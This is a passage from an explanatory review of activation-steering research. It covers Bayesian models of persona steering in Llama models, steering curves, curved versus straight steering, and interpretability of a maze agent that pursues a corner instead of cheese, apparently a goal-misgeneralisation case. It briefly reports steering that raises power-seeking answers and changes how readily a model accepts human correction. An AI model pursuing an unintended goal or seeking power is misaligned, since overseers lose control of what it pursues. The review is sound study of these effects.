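Their model of the result comes from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief. The odds that the persona applies equal the prior odds multiplied by how much better the examples fit the persona than its absence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier work had found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues use N^(1−α), where α sets how quickly the returns diminish. Steering then acts like a change in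 the prior:

log-odds = *a·m* + *b* + γN^(1−α).

Here *m* is the steering strength, *a* is the effect of each unit of it, *b* is the model's starting inclination and γ is the weight of the examples. The probability is σ(log-odds). (One equation in the paper puts a minus sign in front of the log-odds, which contradicts the others.)

The term *a·m* depends on the linear representation hypothesis. In Bigelow and colleagues' version, a layer's activations are roughly a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. Adding *m* copies of one direction raises the reading for that concept (the dot product of the activations with its direction) by *m* times the direction's squared length and leaves the other readings almost unchanged. If the log-odds are linear in that reading, each unit of steering changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever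 the prompt.

The formula predicted the model's behaviour closely, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured probabilities. To test it, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants for each persona while holding back about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, then predicted the probabilities at those strengths. Most predictions therefore only interpolated between strengths used in the fit. The correlation was also 0.98 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and 0.97 to 0.98 for two models from other developers. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that Llama-3.1-8B was already inclined to show.

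The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one. This happens where the log-odds are zero:

N* = [−(*a·m* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the crossing comes at 64 examples without steering, at 36 when *m* is 1 and at 16 when *m* is 2. Predicted and measured crossings correlated at 0.97 in the main experiment.

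With the same constants, the effect of one unit of steering depends heavily on how many examples are already in the prompt. Raising *m* from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 2% to 5% with no examples, from 27% to 50% with 36 examples, and from 95% to 98% with 196. A researcher who tested the vector only on a prompt with no examples would think it very weak.

Bigelow and colleagues call the regions on either side of the crossing "phases" and warn that a small change in context or steering could alter behaviour suddenly and dramatically. Their own curves are more gradual than this suggests, since steering had a roughly linear effect on the probability for strengths between −1 and 1. Behaviour jumps at N* only if *a* or γ is large enough to make the curve steep, or if the program always picks the likelier answer.

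Each of the 725 measurements is an average over 100 prompts with different examples and questions, so a smooth curve could hide sudden switches that happen at different steering strengths for different questions. The researchers say that their formula fits such averages better than it fits the raw data. They also chose the layer where steering worked best, and most other layers showed no clear effect. Steering had no clear effect at all in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, perhaps because that model encodes the personas non-linearly or because the vectors failed to capture them.

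The linear relationship also held only up to a steering strength of about 3 for the first three personas and 1.5 for the two concerned with nihilism. Beyond that, more steering stopped helping, and the average probability of the persona's answer drifted towards one half, even with many examples in the prompt.

### When there are more than two options

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive an S-shaped curve, but without assuming that the steering vector is the true direction of a concept. They replace the language model with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each text in the training data gets its own list of activations, which training can set freely, and one matrix turns these activations into a logit for every possible next word. They also assume that the model has learned the frequencies in its training data perfectly, that every word belongs to exactly one concept and that no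 text mixes concepts, though they concede that real texts don't look like this.

In this model, steering multiplies the probability of each word by e^(*m*·M), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Each word's M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the word is after texts that express the concept than after the comparison texts. With only two words, this gives exactly the sigmoid curve from the fork, with *a* equal to the difference between their values of M.

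Adding a third word makes a difference. Suppose an agent can write its next move as "wait", "walk" or "run", where "walk" and "run" both mean going for the ball. Let M be 0 for "wait", 1 for "walk" and 2 for "run", with starting probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%.

| Steering strength | Wait | Walk | Run | Walk or run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 23% | 42% | 65% |
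| 3 | 9% | 15% | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 92% | 99% |

"Walk" rises and then falls, although steering favours it throughout, because "run" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words rise and then fall in this way. The exceptions are the words with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Words that belong to the target concept also peak later than other words, and their total probability follows an S-shape, as in the last column. A researcher who plotted only "walk" would wrongly conclude that strong steering weakens the agent's pursuit of the ball, when it only changes how the agent pursues it.

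The S-shape here is only approximately a sigmoid. In the table, the log-odds of going for the ball rise by 1.3 between strengths 0 and 1 and by 1.9 between 3 and 4, because "run" makes up a growing share of the total. Bigelow and colleagues' straight line is therefore most accurate when each side of the choice contains one option, or several that respond equally to steering.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, ranging from a one-layer network with about 9 million weights to one with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They consistently found the predicted rise and fall in the probability of single words, and cross-entropy that grew with the square of the steering strength near zero. Halving a small strength should therefore cut the increase in cross-entropy to about a quarter, while the effect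 on behaviour falls only by about half.

The curves for whole concepts were S-shaped more often than not. The pattern broke down most when the researchers steered early layers, and concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy did. Sometimes punctuation dominated the output. In one small model steered towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the language model judging the texts had wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the false peak.

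Judging finished texts can also make a gradual change in the network look sudden. The researchers sampled 384 texts at each steering strength. If steering raised the chance of an "evil" text from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tenfold increase, most samples of that size would still contain none. The curve would stay at zero and then seem to rise suddenly once such texts became common enough to appear in the sample.

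### Why extreme steering makes every prompt alike

Unlike the simplified model, real language models normalise their activations, rescaling them to a standard size, before each main operation and again before computing the final logits. This limits what steering can do.

Two prompts might produce the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4). Rescaled to length 1, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are easy to tell apart. Adding the steering vector (3, 4) at strength 100 turns the original activations into (304, 400) and (300, 404), which rescale to about (0.61, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.80). The difference between the prompts has almost disappeared, because rescaling shrinks it along with everything else. The later layers also normalise their inputs, so what they add is bounded and can't make up for the loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength grows without limit, the output comes to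 depend only on the steering vector.

This might explain why the average probability of giving a persona's answer ended up at one half in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment. Suppose extreme steering makes the model answer "Yes" to every statement with 80% probability. It then gives the persona's answer 80% of the time when that answer is "Yes" and 20% of the time when it is "No". Half the statements call for each answer, so the average is 50%, as it would be for any other probability of "Yes". The model could therefore strongly prefer one word even though the average makes it look as though it is guessing.

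In a maze, an agent at the same limit would act the same way whether the ball was on the left, on the right or absent. Its response curve would be flat at high strengths, but the flat part would not show how strong the agent's goal of reaching the ball can become.

How quickly a curve flattens also depends on what the researcher varies. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) compares two ways of strengthening an intervention. Increasing a scaling factor shifted the model's activations by almost the full amount immediately, while increasing the number of layers that received the intervention shifted them smoothly. These measurements are of activations, not behaviour, but they show that a switch-like change can come from the researcher's choice of what to vary.

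### When the straight path is the wrong one

Increasing the strength of a steering vector moves a network's activations along a straight line. If the network represents a concept along a curve, that line leaves the region where activations from ordinary inputs lie, and this alone can cause a sudden change in behaviour.

Suppose two activations encode the direction of the ball as a point on a circle, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0) and south at (0, −1). Later layers send the agent in the direction whose position on the circle is nearest to the point. As the ball moves from north through east to south, the point moves round the circle and the agent turns gradually. A researcher who steers the activations from north to south moves the point in a straight line through (0, 0). The nearest direction is north until the point reaches the centre and south after that, so the agent never heads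 east. The response looks like a switch, although the network encodes direction smoothly and the agent normally responds to it smoothly.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They found that the model's activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop. When they moved the activations along the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved them in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line it sometimes went to unrelated words.

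The same happened with months, letters and ages. With ages, the distance between two activations along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the difference between the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for the straight-line distance. The researchers also trained a network to predict video frames of a car climbing a hill. Moving the network's activations in a straight line from one position to another made the car blur and then reappear at the far end, while following the curve moved it smoothly up the slope. The researchers chose tasks whose answers have a natural order, so the results don't show that every concept lies on a curve.

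Steering in a straight line can also change something that the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model long lists of random numbers and looked at which numbers it predicted next. Its activations for different averages lay along a curve. Steering halfway along a straight line from an average of 300 to one of 700 brought the average prediction to 500, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to what it should have been. Similarly, a probe trained to separate two neighbouring averages worked poorly on averages further along the curve.

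Wide predictions are not always a sign of an unnatural state. When Sarfati and colleagues abruptly changed the average of the numbers in the prompt from 300 to 700, the model's predictions also spread out for a while before settling. A change in the model's input can therefore take it off the curve without any steering.

In practice, curved steering does not always have a larger effect than straight steering. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on eight traits in two small models. Curved steering had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons, straight steering in five, and one was a tie. In Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but straight steering was far better at making the model rude.

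The gap was largest in Phi-3.5-mini, where straight steering raised the probability of answers that accept human correction by 2 points and curved steering by 93. A flat response to a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that the concept has no influence on behaviour. This makes it more plausible that phi-4-mini-instruct, a model from the same family, did represent the personas that Bigelow and colleagues failed to steer, though nobody has tested that model with curved steering.

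Bigelow and colleagues' straight line can still be a good approximation, because a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight and because their questions offered only two answers, with none in between to skip. An agent that either goes for the ball or doesn't likewise has no intermediate behaviour to skip. The risk of skipping intermediate values is greater if the representation encodes a quantity with many values, such as the ball's direction or distance. A researcher who finds a jump there can check it by resampling from mazes with intermediate values. If the behaviour then changes gradually, the straight path caused the jump.

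## Does a stronger cheese signal make the maze agent seek cheese more?

The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied faces much the same choice as the agent at the fork, with cheese instead of the ball. Weakening its cheese signal greatly reduces cheese-seeking, while strengthening the signal usually has no effect. Yet when nobody alters the signal, the agent goes for the cheese more often the closer the cheese is, so its cheese-seeking seems to vary by degrees.

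### An agent with two learned pulls

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something its training was not meant to reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the design to Hubinger, who in 2019 suggested a navigation task in which the reward's usual location could become a goal in its own right. In the simplest version, the cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and walked to the corner.

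They trained fifteen such networks. The first was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, the second with it anywhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mainly examined the network trained with a 5 by 5 cheese region. It has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and no memory. At every step it receives a small picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The mazes are at most 25 by 25 squares and have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps, and by the end networks of this kind reached the cheese in nearly every run.

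In the training mazes, heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner usually meant making the same moves. When the cheese can be anywhere, the two goals can require different moves. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the paths to the cheese and the corner often overlap before splitting at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The same network turns towards the cheese at some decision squares and towards the corner at others. Describing the agent as drawn only to the cheese and the corner is a simplification, since in some mazes it goes to neither and settles on the right-hand side, well below the corner.

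### Which mazes send the agent to the cheese

To find out what affects the agent's choice, Mini and colleagues ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. They then used logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. With three distances as inputs, the model predicted correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held back from the fit. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese gave an accuracy of 71.4%.

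| Distance | Weight in the regression | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. The researchers trust the signs of the weights more than their sizes because the distances are correlated. For example, the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it have a correlation of 0.886, and a regression can divide the weight between two such measures almost arbitrarily. The signs stayed the same when the researchers split the data in 2,000 different ways.

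They also ran the regression on the networks trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative weights in all thirteen. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was less consistent, with a negative weight in nine networks, zero in three and a positive one in the 14 by 14 network. (The 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the corner region, so there was nothing to predict.)

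The straight-line effect, mentioned earlier as evidence against an agent with one fixed objective, is less certain than it first appeared. Peli Grietzer, who carried out the statistical analysis, repeated it on another 10,000 runs and found that leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. He now has low confidence in the effect.

The cheese's distance from the corner matters much more. In one maze, the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese near its starting point. A single objective might still explain this. Peli Grietzer suggests modelling an agent that gains value at every step from being near the corner, gains a fixed amount from reaching the cheese, and does not account for the run ending there. He doubts this model would predict the agent's choices well but says it deserves a fair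 test.

He also describes the effect of distance as fairly smooth, with no jumps or thresholds. The regression alone can't establish this, because logistic regression fits a smooth curve whatever the data look like. Each maze was also run only once, so the gradual average could come from sharp cutoffs that differ from maze to maze. And the agent has to make more correct moves in a row to reach distant cheese, so its success rate would fall with distance even if the cheese influenced each move equally strongly.

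Two other observations make a graded pull more likely. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed, the probability of the first move towards the cheese reliably fell. That is the probability of a single move, so a longer chain of moves can't explain the drop. Across 100 decision squares, the median probability of the move towards the cheese was 0.81, so at many forks the network's output lies between the extremes.

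Peli Grietzer suspects that the agent is drawn to the cheese more strongly when a maze resembles those where moving towards the cheese earned reward. In training, the agent made nearly all of these rewarded moves when the cheese was close to both the agent and the corner. In other mazes, the agent's tendency to go for the cheese might weaken gradually as the cheese gets farther from either one.

### Eleven channels and one very large edit

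The eleven channels that track the cheese lie about halfway through the network, and their high values move when the cheese moves. In channel 55, one of the eleven, the activation is usually about 0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere.

The researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, but in only 11% when its cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

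A stricter comparison, which averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Resampling the eleven channels changed the probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the replacement values came from a random maze, and by 0.88% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For eleven channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only a few squares in a maze are forks between cheese and corner, where the location of the cheese decides the move, so averaging over every square could easily hide a large effect at the forks.

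Setting channel 55 to zero slightly but reliably weakened cheese-seeking in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect. The effect was probably small because the other ten channels still marked the cheese.

Raising the channel had a much larger effect. The clamped activation mentioned earlier was in this channel, and was set to +5.5, about nine times its natural value. The agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze, even if that meant ignoring real cheese. The researchers chose +5.5 because it worked better than natural values. This is some evidence of graded influence, since pursuit increased with the signal somewhere between 0.6 and 5.5. However, they tuned the number by hand on a single maze, and that range is almost entirely above what the network produces on its own.

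The researchers measured how well an edit redirects the agent by computing the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path from the start to a target square. If every move has the same probability, the score equals that probability, however long the path is. They removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. This gap compounds with each step. On a twenty-step path, an agent that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete the path without a mistake in about 0.02% of runs, compared with 0.07% at 0.695. Both percentages are tiny, but the average scores combine squares the agent reaches easily with others it hardly ever reaches.

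Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, including one that raised the activation in channel 55 to nine times the level that real cheese produces. This is probably because real cheese also activates parts of the network that the researchers had not identified. The height of one activation is a poor measure of the strength of the whole cheese signal.

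The researchers' comparison of different edit sizes supports this. Editing several channels redirected the agent more successfully than editing one, even when the single-channel edit was larger. When they edited all eleven channels, they settled on a value of only +1.0 for each edited activation. If the later layers simply added the channels together, a large enough value in one channel should have made up for the other ten. Apparently it couldn't, so either the influence of a single channel levels off, or large values disrupt the agent's navigation before they are strong enough to redirect it.

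The edit also brought the agent to a target less often the further that target was from the agent's usual path to the corner, although it improved the agent's chances at every distance. A graded pull competing with an existing preference for the corner would produce this pattern. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 2% only to 13%.

### Subtraction works and addition doesn't

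The researchers computed the cheese vector separately for each maze, and it covers the whole layer, including the eleven channels. Subtracting it reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the 100 decision squares from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly headed for the corner. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its moves somewhat incoherent, so the large drop comes from something specific to the cheese.

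Adding the vector to the normal activations did almost nothing.

The ceiling of 1 on probabilities isn't enough to explain why addition had a limited effect, even though 0.81 is already high. If we treat the two medians as if they came from one fork, subtraction lowered the log-odds from about 1.5 to −3.5, a change of roughly 5. An equal and opposite change from addition would raise the probability from 0.81 to more than 0.99. At a fork where the agent started with a 30% chance of going for the cheese, the same change would raise that chance to about 98%. Both increases would be easy to see, so the limit must come from somewhere earlier in the network than the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

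### What the cheese vector might be changing

Adding the vector did not make the agent more eager to seek cheese. A vector from one maze also had no effect in another with cheese in a different place, though it often worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results contradicted the researchers' first guess, that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese.

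This pattern suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the agent. The vector would then mean something like "cheese here", and removing it would leave later layers with activations similar to those for an empty square. Mini and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the same maze, one without cheese and one with cheese but with the vector subtracted. In two of the mazes they show, the agent behaved the same in both versions. In a third it behaved differently, so they regard hiding the cheese as an important approximation but not a complete explanation of the vector's effect.

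If the vector marks cheese at a location, that would help explain why adding it does nothing. The cheese is already in plain view, so marking it twice may not make the later layers steer the agent towards it any more strongly. The ordinary signal would already be in the saturated part of the response curve. "Hidden from view" and "saturated" are therefore compatible explanations, since the first describes what the signal represents and the second describes how the rest of the network responds to it.

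Saturation can be consistent with the results for channel 55, where +5.5 worked better than natural values. Those edits raised one activation at a place without cheese, where the other channels did not indicate cheese. When real cheese is present, all eleven channels and probably others are active together, so their combined effect could be close to its limit even though channel 55 alone is not.

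The behavioural results count against another explanation, that the agent's motivation to seek cheese is already at its maximum. The agent still prefers the corner in many mazes and goes for the cheese more readily when the cheese is closer, so its motivation can evidently increase. Turner, who supervised the project, also found that adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze for the 6 by 6 network, even though subtracting the vector had very similar effects on the 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 networks. One maze is not much evidence, but it suggests that addition need not fail in every network of this kind.

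The results fit together if presence and importance are separate. Suppose the log-odds of going for the cheese are

*w*·*f*(*s*) − *c*,

where *s* is the strength of the cheese signal, *f*(*s*) rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, *w* is the weight that the cheese has in the current maze, and *c* is the pull of the corner. Removing the signal takes *f*(*s*) from 1 to 0. Doubling the signal leaves it at 1. Moving the cheese closer increases *w*, so the probability rises even though the signal was already at its limit. With *w* = 5 and *c* = 3.5, for example, the agent goes for the cheese 82% of the time with the signal and 3% of the time without it, close to the measured medians. With *w* = 3, the first figure falls to 38%. Nobody has fitted this formula to the agent, and it leaves open whether *f* rises gradually or jumps.

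### A vector that only works upwards

Turner made a second vector for the same network, for the top-right corner. Earlier observations had shown that the agent was more drawn to the top right when the highest square it could reach was closer to the actual corner. So he copied an ordinary maze, opened a path to the extreme top-right square in the copy, and subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the copy.

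Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, while subtracting it had almost no effect. The cheese vector had shown the reverse pattern. The starting points may explain the difference. An ordinary test maze contains cheese, so the cheese signal is already present and subtracting the cheese vector can remove it. Many ordinary mazes have no path to the extreme corner, so the signal for such a path may be absent, leaving nothing to subtract. Both results are what we would expect if each signal's effect levels off at both ends of its range, with the cheese signal normally near the upper end and the open-corner signal near the lower end.

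Turner also tried several strengths of the corner vector in one maze, which is the closest thing to a sweep on the agent. At a strength of 0.5, the vector changed the agent's moves slightly, and at 1 it drew the agent strongly to the corner. Raising the strength to 5 added little. At 10, the agent mostly moved as it did without the vector, except in the right-most column, where it was more likely to go up. At 20, its behaviour broke down, and it tended to move down or left.

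The small effect at 0.5 suggests a gradual rise, but the results are maps of arrows for a single maze and don't include a measured probability at each strength. A sharp threshold between 0.5 and 1 at some squares could produce similar maps. In small mazes the vector often had less effect, and in one it had none.

Mini and colleagues also combined the two vectors, adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector. The agent ignored the cheese and went further towards the corner. If both vectors had acted on a single switch between "cheese" and "corner", applying the second would probably have changed little once the first had flipped it.

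### Cheese in view but too far away to matter

If the cheese's influence on the agent depends on distance, the network could detect distant cheese without acting on it. A later study of the same network tested this in mazes without walls. Placing cheese in different corners or near the centre changed the agent's moves mainly around the cheese. Far from it, the agent behaved almost as if there were no cheese.

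The study then trained probes to detect from the network's activations whether there was cheese anywhere in the maze. They were perfectly accurate in most layers and about 90% accurate at the layer that produces the action scores. In the layer with the eleven cheese channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. The author had expected the probes to fail at some later layer whenever the cheese was too far away to matter, which would have revealed where the network discards the information, but found no such failure. Detecting the cheese was easy because only the agent and the cheese varied in these empty mazes, so the high scores mainly show that the network keeps the information.

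A probe could also predict the distance between the agent and the cheese, explaining 98% of its variation from 10,000 activations in the layer with the cheese channels. A few layers later, the network represented this distance more compactly, so a single activation gave a much better estimate than one from the earlier layer.

To find which layers take distance into account, the study compared activations with and without cheese as the agent moved diagonally away from it. In early layers, the difference barely depended on distance. In later layers, it was largest when the agent stood next to the cheese and had mostly faded at about four diagonal squares. This suggests that early layers record that cheese is present, while later ones adjust its influence according to distance. If so, the cheese channels alone would poorly predict how hard the agent will pursue the cheese, because the same signal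 can have a large effect nearby and almost none across the maze.

The shape of this decline is uncertain. The study describes the change in behaviour as abrupt near the cheese, but it shows this with arrows on a map and doesn't plot the probability of a move against distance. The measurements that fade with distance are the sizes of activation differences, and a large difference doesn't necessarily change the action. Mazes without walls are also very unlike the mazes the agent trained on, and in the middle of them the agent showed no clear direction when there was no cheese.

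### Would better training remove the intermediate pulls?

A reader who commented on Peli Grietzer's analysis argued that the agent is too weak to support broad conclusions. The reader thought the distances predict behaviour only because the agent doesn't always get the cheese, and that a slightly better training process would produce an agent that always does, leaving no intermediate pull to explain. The reader offered even odds that a stronger training algorithm, DreamerV3, would produce an agent that reached the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes.

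One of the researchers replied that the agent had learned its training task well. It reached the cheese nearly every time in training, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Networks that a team member trained from scratch behaved similarly. Even the 15 by 15 network sometimes went to the corner instead of to the cheese, although in many of its training mazes the cheese could appear across much or all of the maze. But he accepted that scattering the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze might well produce an agent with a more general attraction to cheese.

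The reply works better against the objection that the agent had too little training than against the objection that its training had too little variety. An agent that already collects nearly every reward has little to gain from unlearning its attraction to the corner, so longer training on the same mazes might change very little. But Langosco and colleagues found that when cheese was placed across a larger region in training, the agent did better with randomly placed cheese, although it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a game where the agent normally finds a coin at the end of each level, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it.

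In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) saw a similar conflict disappear during training. They put the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of runs and anywhere in the maze in the others. At first, their agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next, it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. Its performance improved sharply at the transitions between these stages. Here the agent stopped favouring the corner because doing so reduced its reward in many of the training mazes.

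These results support the reader's prediction that a different training set can produce an agent that seeks cheese almost exclusively. But goals may still influence behaviour by degrees, even in well-trained agents, wherever training doesn't determine a choice, and no training set determines every choice an agent might later face.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined many such open choices, where training had not specified how to choose between two unfamiliar objects. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in 8 by 8 mazes. Some agents had one goal object, and others were given a second in a later stage of training. The researchers then ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

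The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the log-odds of choosing one object over another equal the difference between their scores. For example, an agent that chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time should choose the cross over the diamond 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the researchers correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

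The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent. This is weaker evidence that they were graded, because the accuracy figure measures only how often the prediction named the right favourite. An agent that always chose the higher-ranked object would also do well on this test. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task, so further training need not erase an earlier preference.

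### The curves that are still missing

Nobody has measured how the 5 by 5 agent's probability of going for the cheese changes as the cheese signal rises from absent to normal. Mini and colleagues tried other strengths for both of their vectors and found no appreciable difference, but they were looking for the most effective setting and published no curve.

Nobody has tested the channels in small steps either, whether by moving all eleven from their values without cheese to their values with cheese or by moving channel 55 alone from −0.2 to 0.6. It is also unclear how much the natural signal varies. If channel 55 stays close to 0.6 wherever the cheese is, the encoding is nearly all-or-nothing, and the effect of distance must come from elsewhere in the network. If the value falls as the cheese gets further from the corner, part of the graded behaviour could start in the channel.

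Subtracting half of the cheese vector, even at a single decision square, would help show how the agent's behaviour depends on the strength of the signal. At a fork where the probability of heading for the cheese is 0.81 normally and 0.03 with the whole vector subtracted, subtracting half should give about 0.27 if the log-odds change linearly. A result still close to 0.81 would suggest that half the signal is enough for nearly the full effect. If the probability fell to near 0.03, that would mean the agent needs most of the signal to seek the cheese at its normal rate.

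## What happens when several targets or plans compete inside one agent?

When an agent has several things to pursue, its internal signals have to determine both which it pursues first and how hard it tries. In an agent that collects coloured keys, the overall level of its activations helps determine which key it goes for. In agents that plan routes for boxes, the signals for rival routes weaken each other until only one is left. Both kinds of agent turn continuous numbers into an all-or-nothing choice.

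### Four targets in the same channels

Heist is a maze game from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. In a full level, the agent has to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one to unlock three doors and reach a gem. In a follow-up to the work on the maze agent, researchers trained a small image-processing network until it had mastered Heist. When they removed the doors so that the agent could walk straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first in about 93% of runs.

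Because the maze agent had channels that tracked the cheese, the researchers checked whether this network had separate channels for the blue key, the green key and so on. They built a T-shaped maze with a single item at the end of one arm and let the agent walk towards the item once. At every step, they gave the network four versions of the picture, which differed only in whether the item was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem.

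The same channels responded to all four items. In the channels that differed most, average activation rose and fell in much the same way during the walk, but at a different height for each item. The correlation between the curves averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the last image-processing layer. Correlation ignores height (1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13 correlate perfectly), so these figures show that the items share a pattern, and the gaps between the curves distinguish the items.

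The height of the activation might instead reflect how far the game has progressed, and only indirectly which item comes next. A maze that contains only a red key looks like an ordinary level in which the agent has already collected the blue and green keys.

### Adding one number to every activation

If the activation level helps determine the agent's target, shifting it should change the target. To test this, the researchers put the agent in a cross-shaped maze without doors, with one item in each arm, and varied the arrangement of items between runs. They then added the same number, called an offset, to every activation in the last image-processing layer.

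| Offset | Item the agent favoured | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |

The agent could still find its way around, although at the extremes it more often collected nothing.

Here a continuous quantity acts as a label that selects among separate targets, so a larger activation need not mean a stronger desire. The offset is one number, identical in every channel and at every place in the maze, and it contains no information about green keys. Moving it in one direction raises the green key's share from at most 7% to 94%, and moving it in the opposite direction sends the agent to the red key. A plot of the green key alone would show only the rise, which could be misread as the offset making the agent want the green key more.

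The offset needed to select a given item varies by layer, however. In the second layer, an offset of only +0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs, whereas in the last image-processing layer red had required a negative offset. The gem was hardest to select in the last layer, where the best offset sent the agent to it in 3% of runs, and easiest in the first, where the best offset did so in 50%. The researchers could not predict which offset would lead to which item.

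The percentages combine runs with different arrangements of the items across the arms, so they can't show whether the agent switches gradually or abruptly in any one arrangement.

### Negative values that mark unfinished parts of the maze

The researchers found a likely reason for the changing level by tracking activations through whole games. The average activation in one channel of the last image-processing layer started at −12.6 and ended at −0.8, jumping each time the agent collected an item. The channel's values were strongly negative along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and rose to nearly zero around each item's location once the agent had collected it. The average therefore depends on how much of the maze is unfinished.

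This would explain why a positive offset leads to the green key. Raising every activation makes the network's state look more like a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone and the green one is next. It doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, because lowering every activation should make the state look like an even earlier stage, with blue still first. The researchers are unsure why this doesn't happen.

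To test the map, they set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross and left the walls unchanged. The agent went to the fourth arm in every run, and rearranging the items made no difference. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect reliably, and leaving out one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

The researchers call this spatial gating. They say the negative values both mark places worth visiting and suppress later targets until their turn comes. The zeroing test supports the first description better. If negative values in an arm kept the agent out, removing them should have led it to enter, but it stayed away. In this layer, a lower number seems to be a stronger signal to visit a place. The test compares only the usual values and zero, so it doesn't show whether the attraction of an arm would fade gradually. Halving the negative values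 in one arm would be a simple way to test this.

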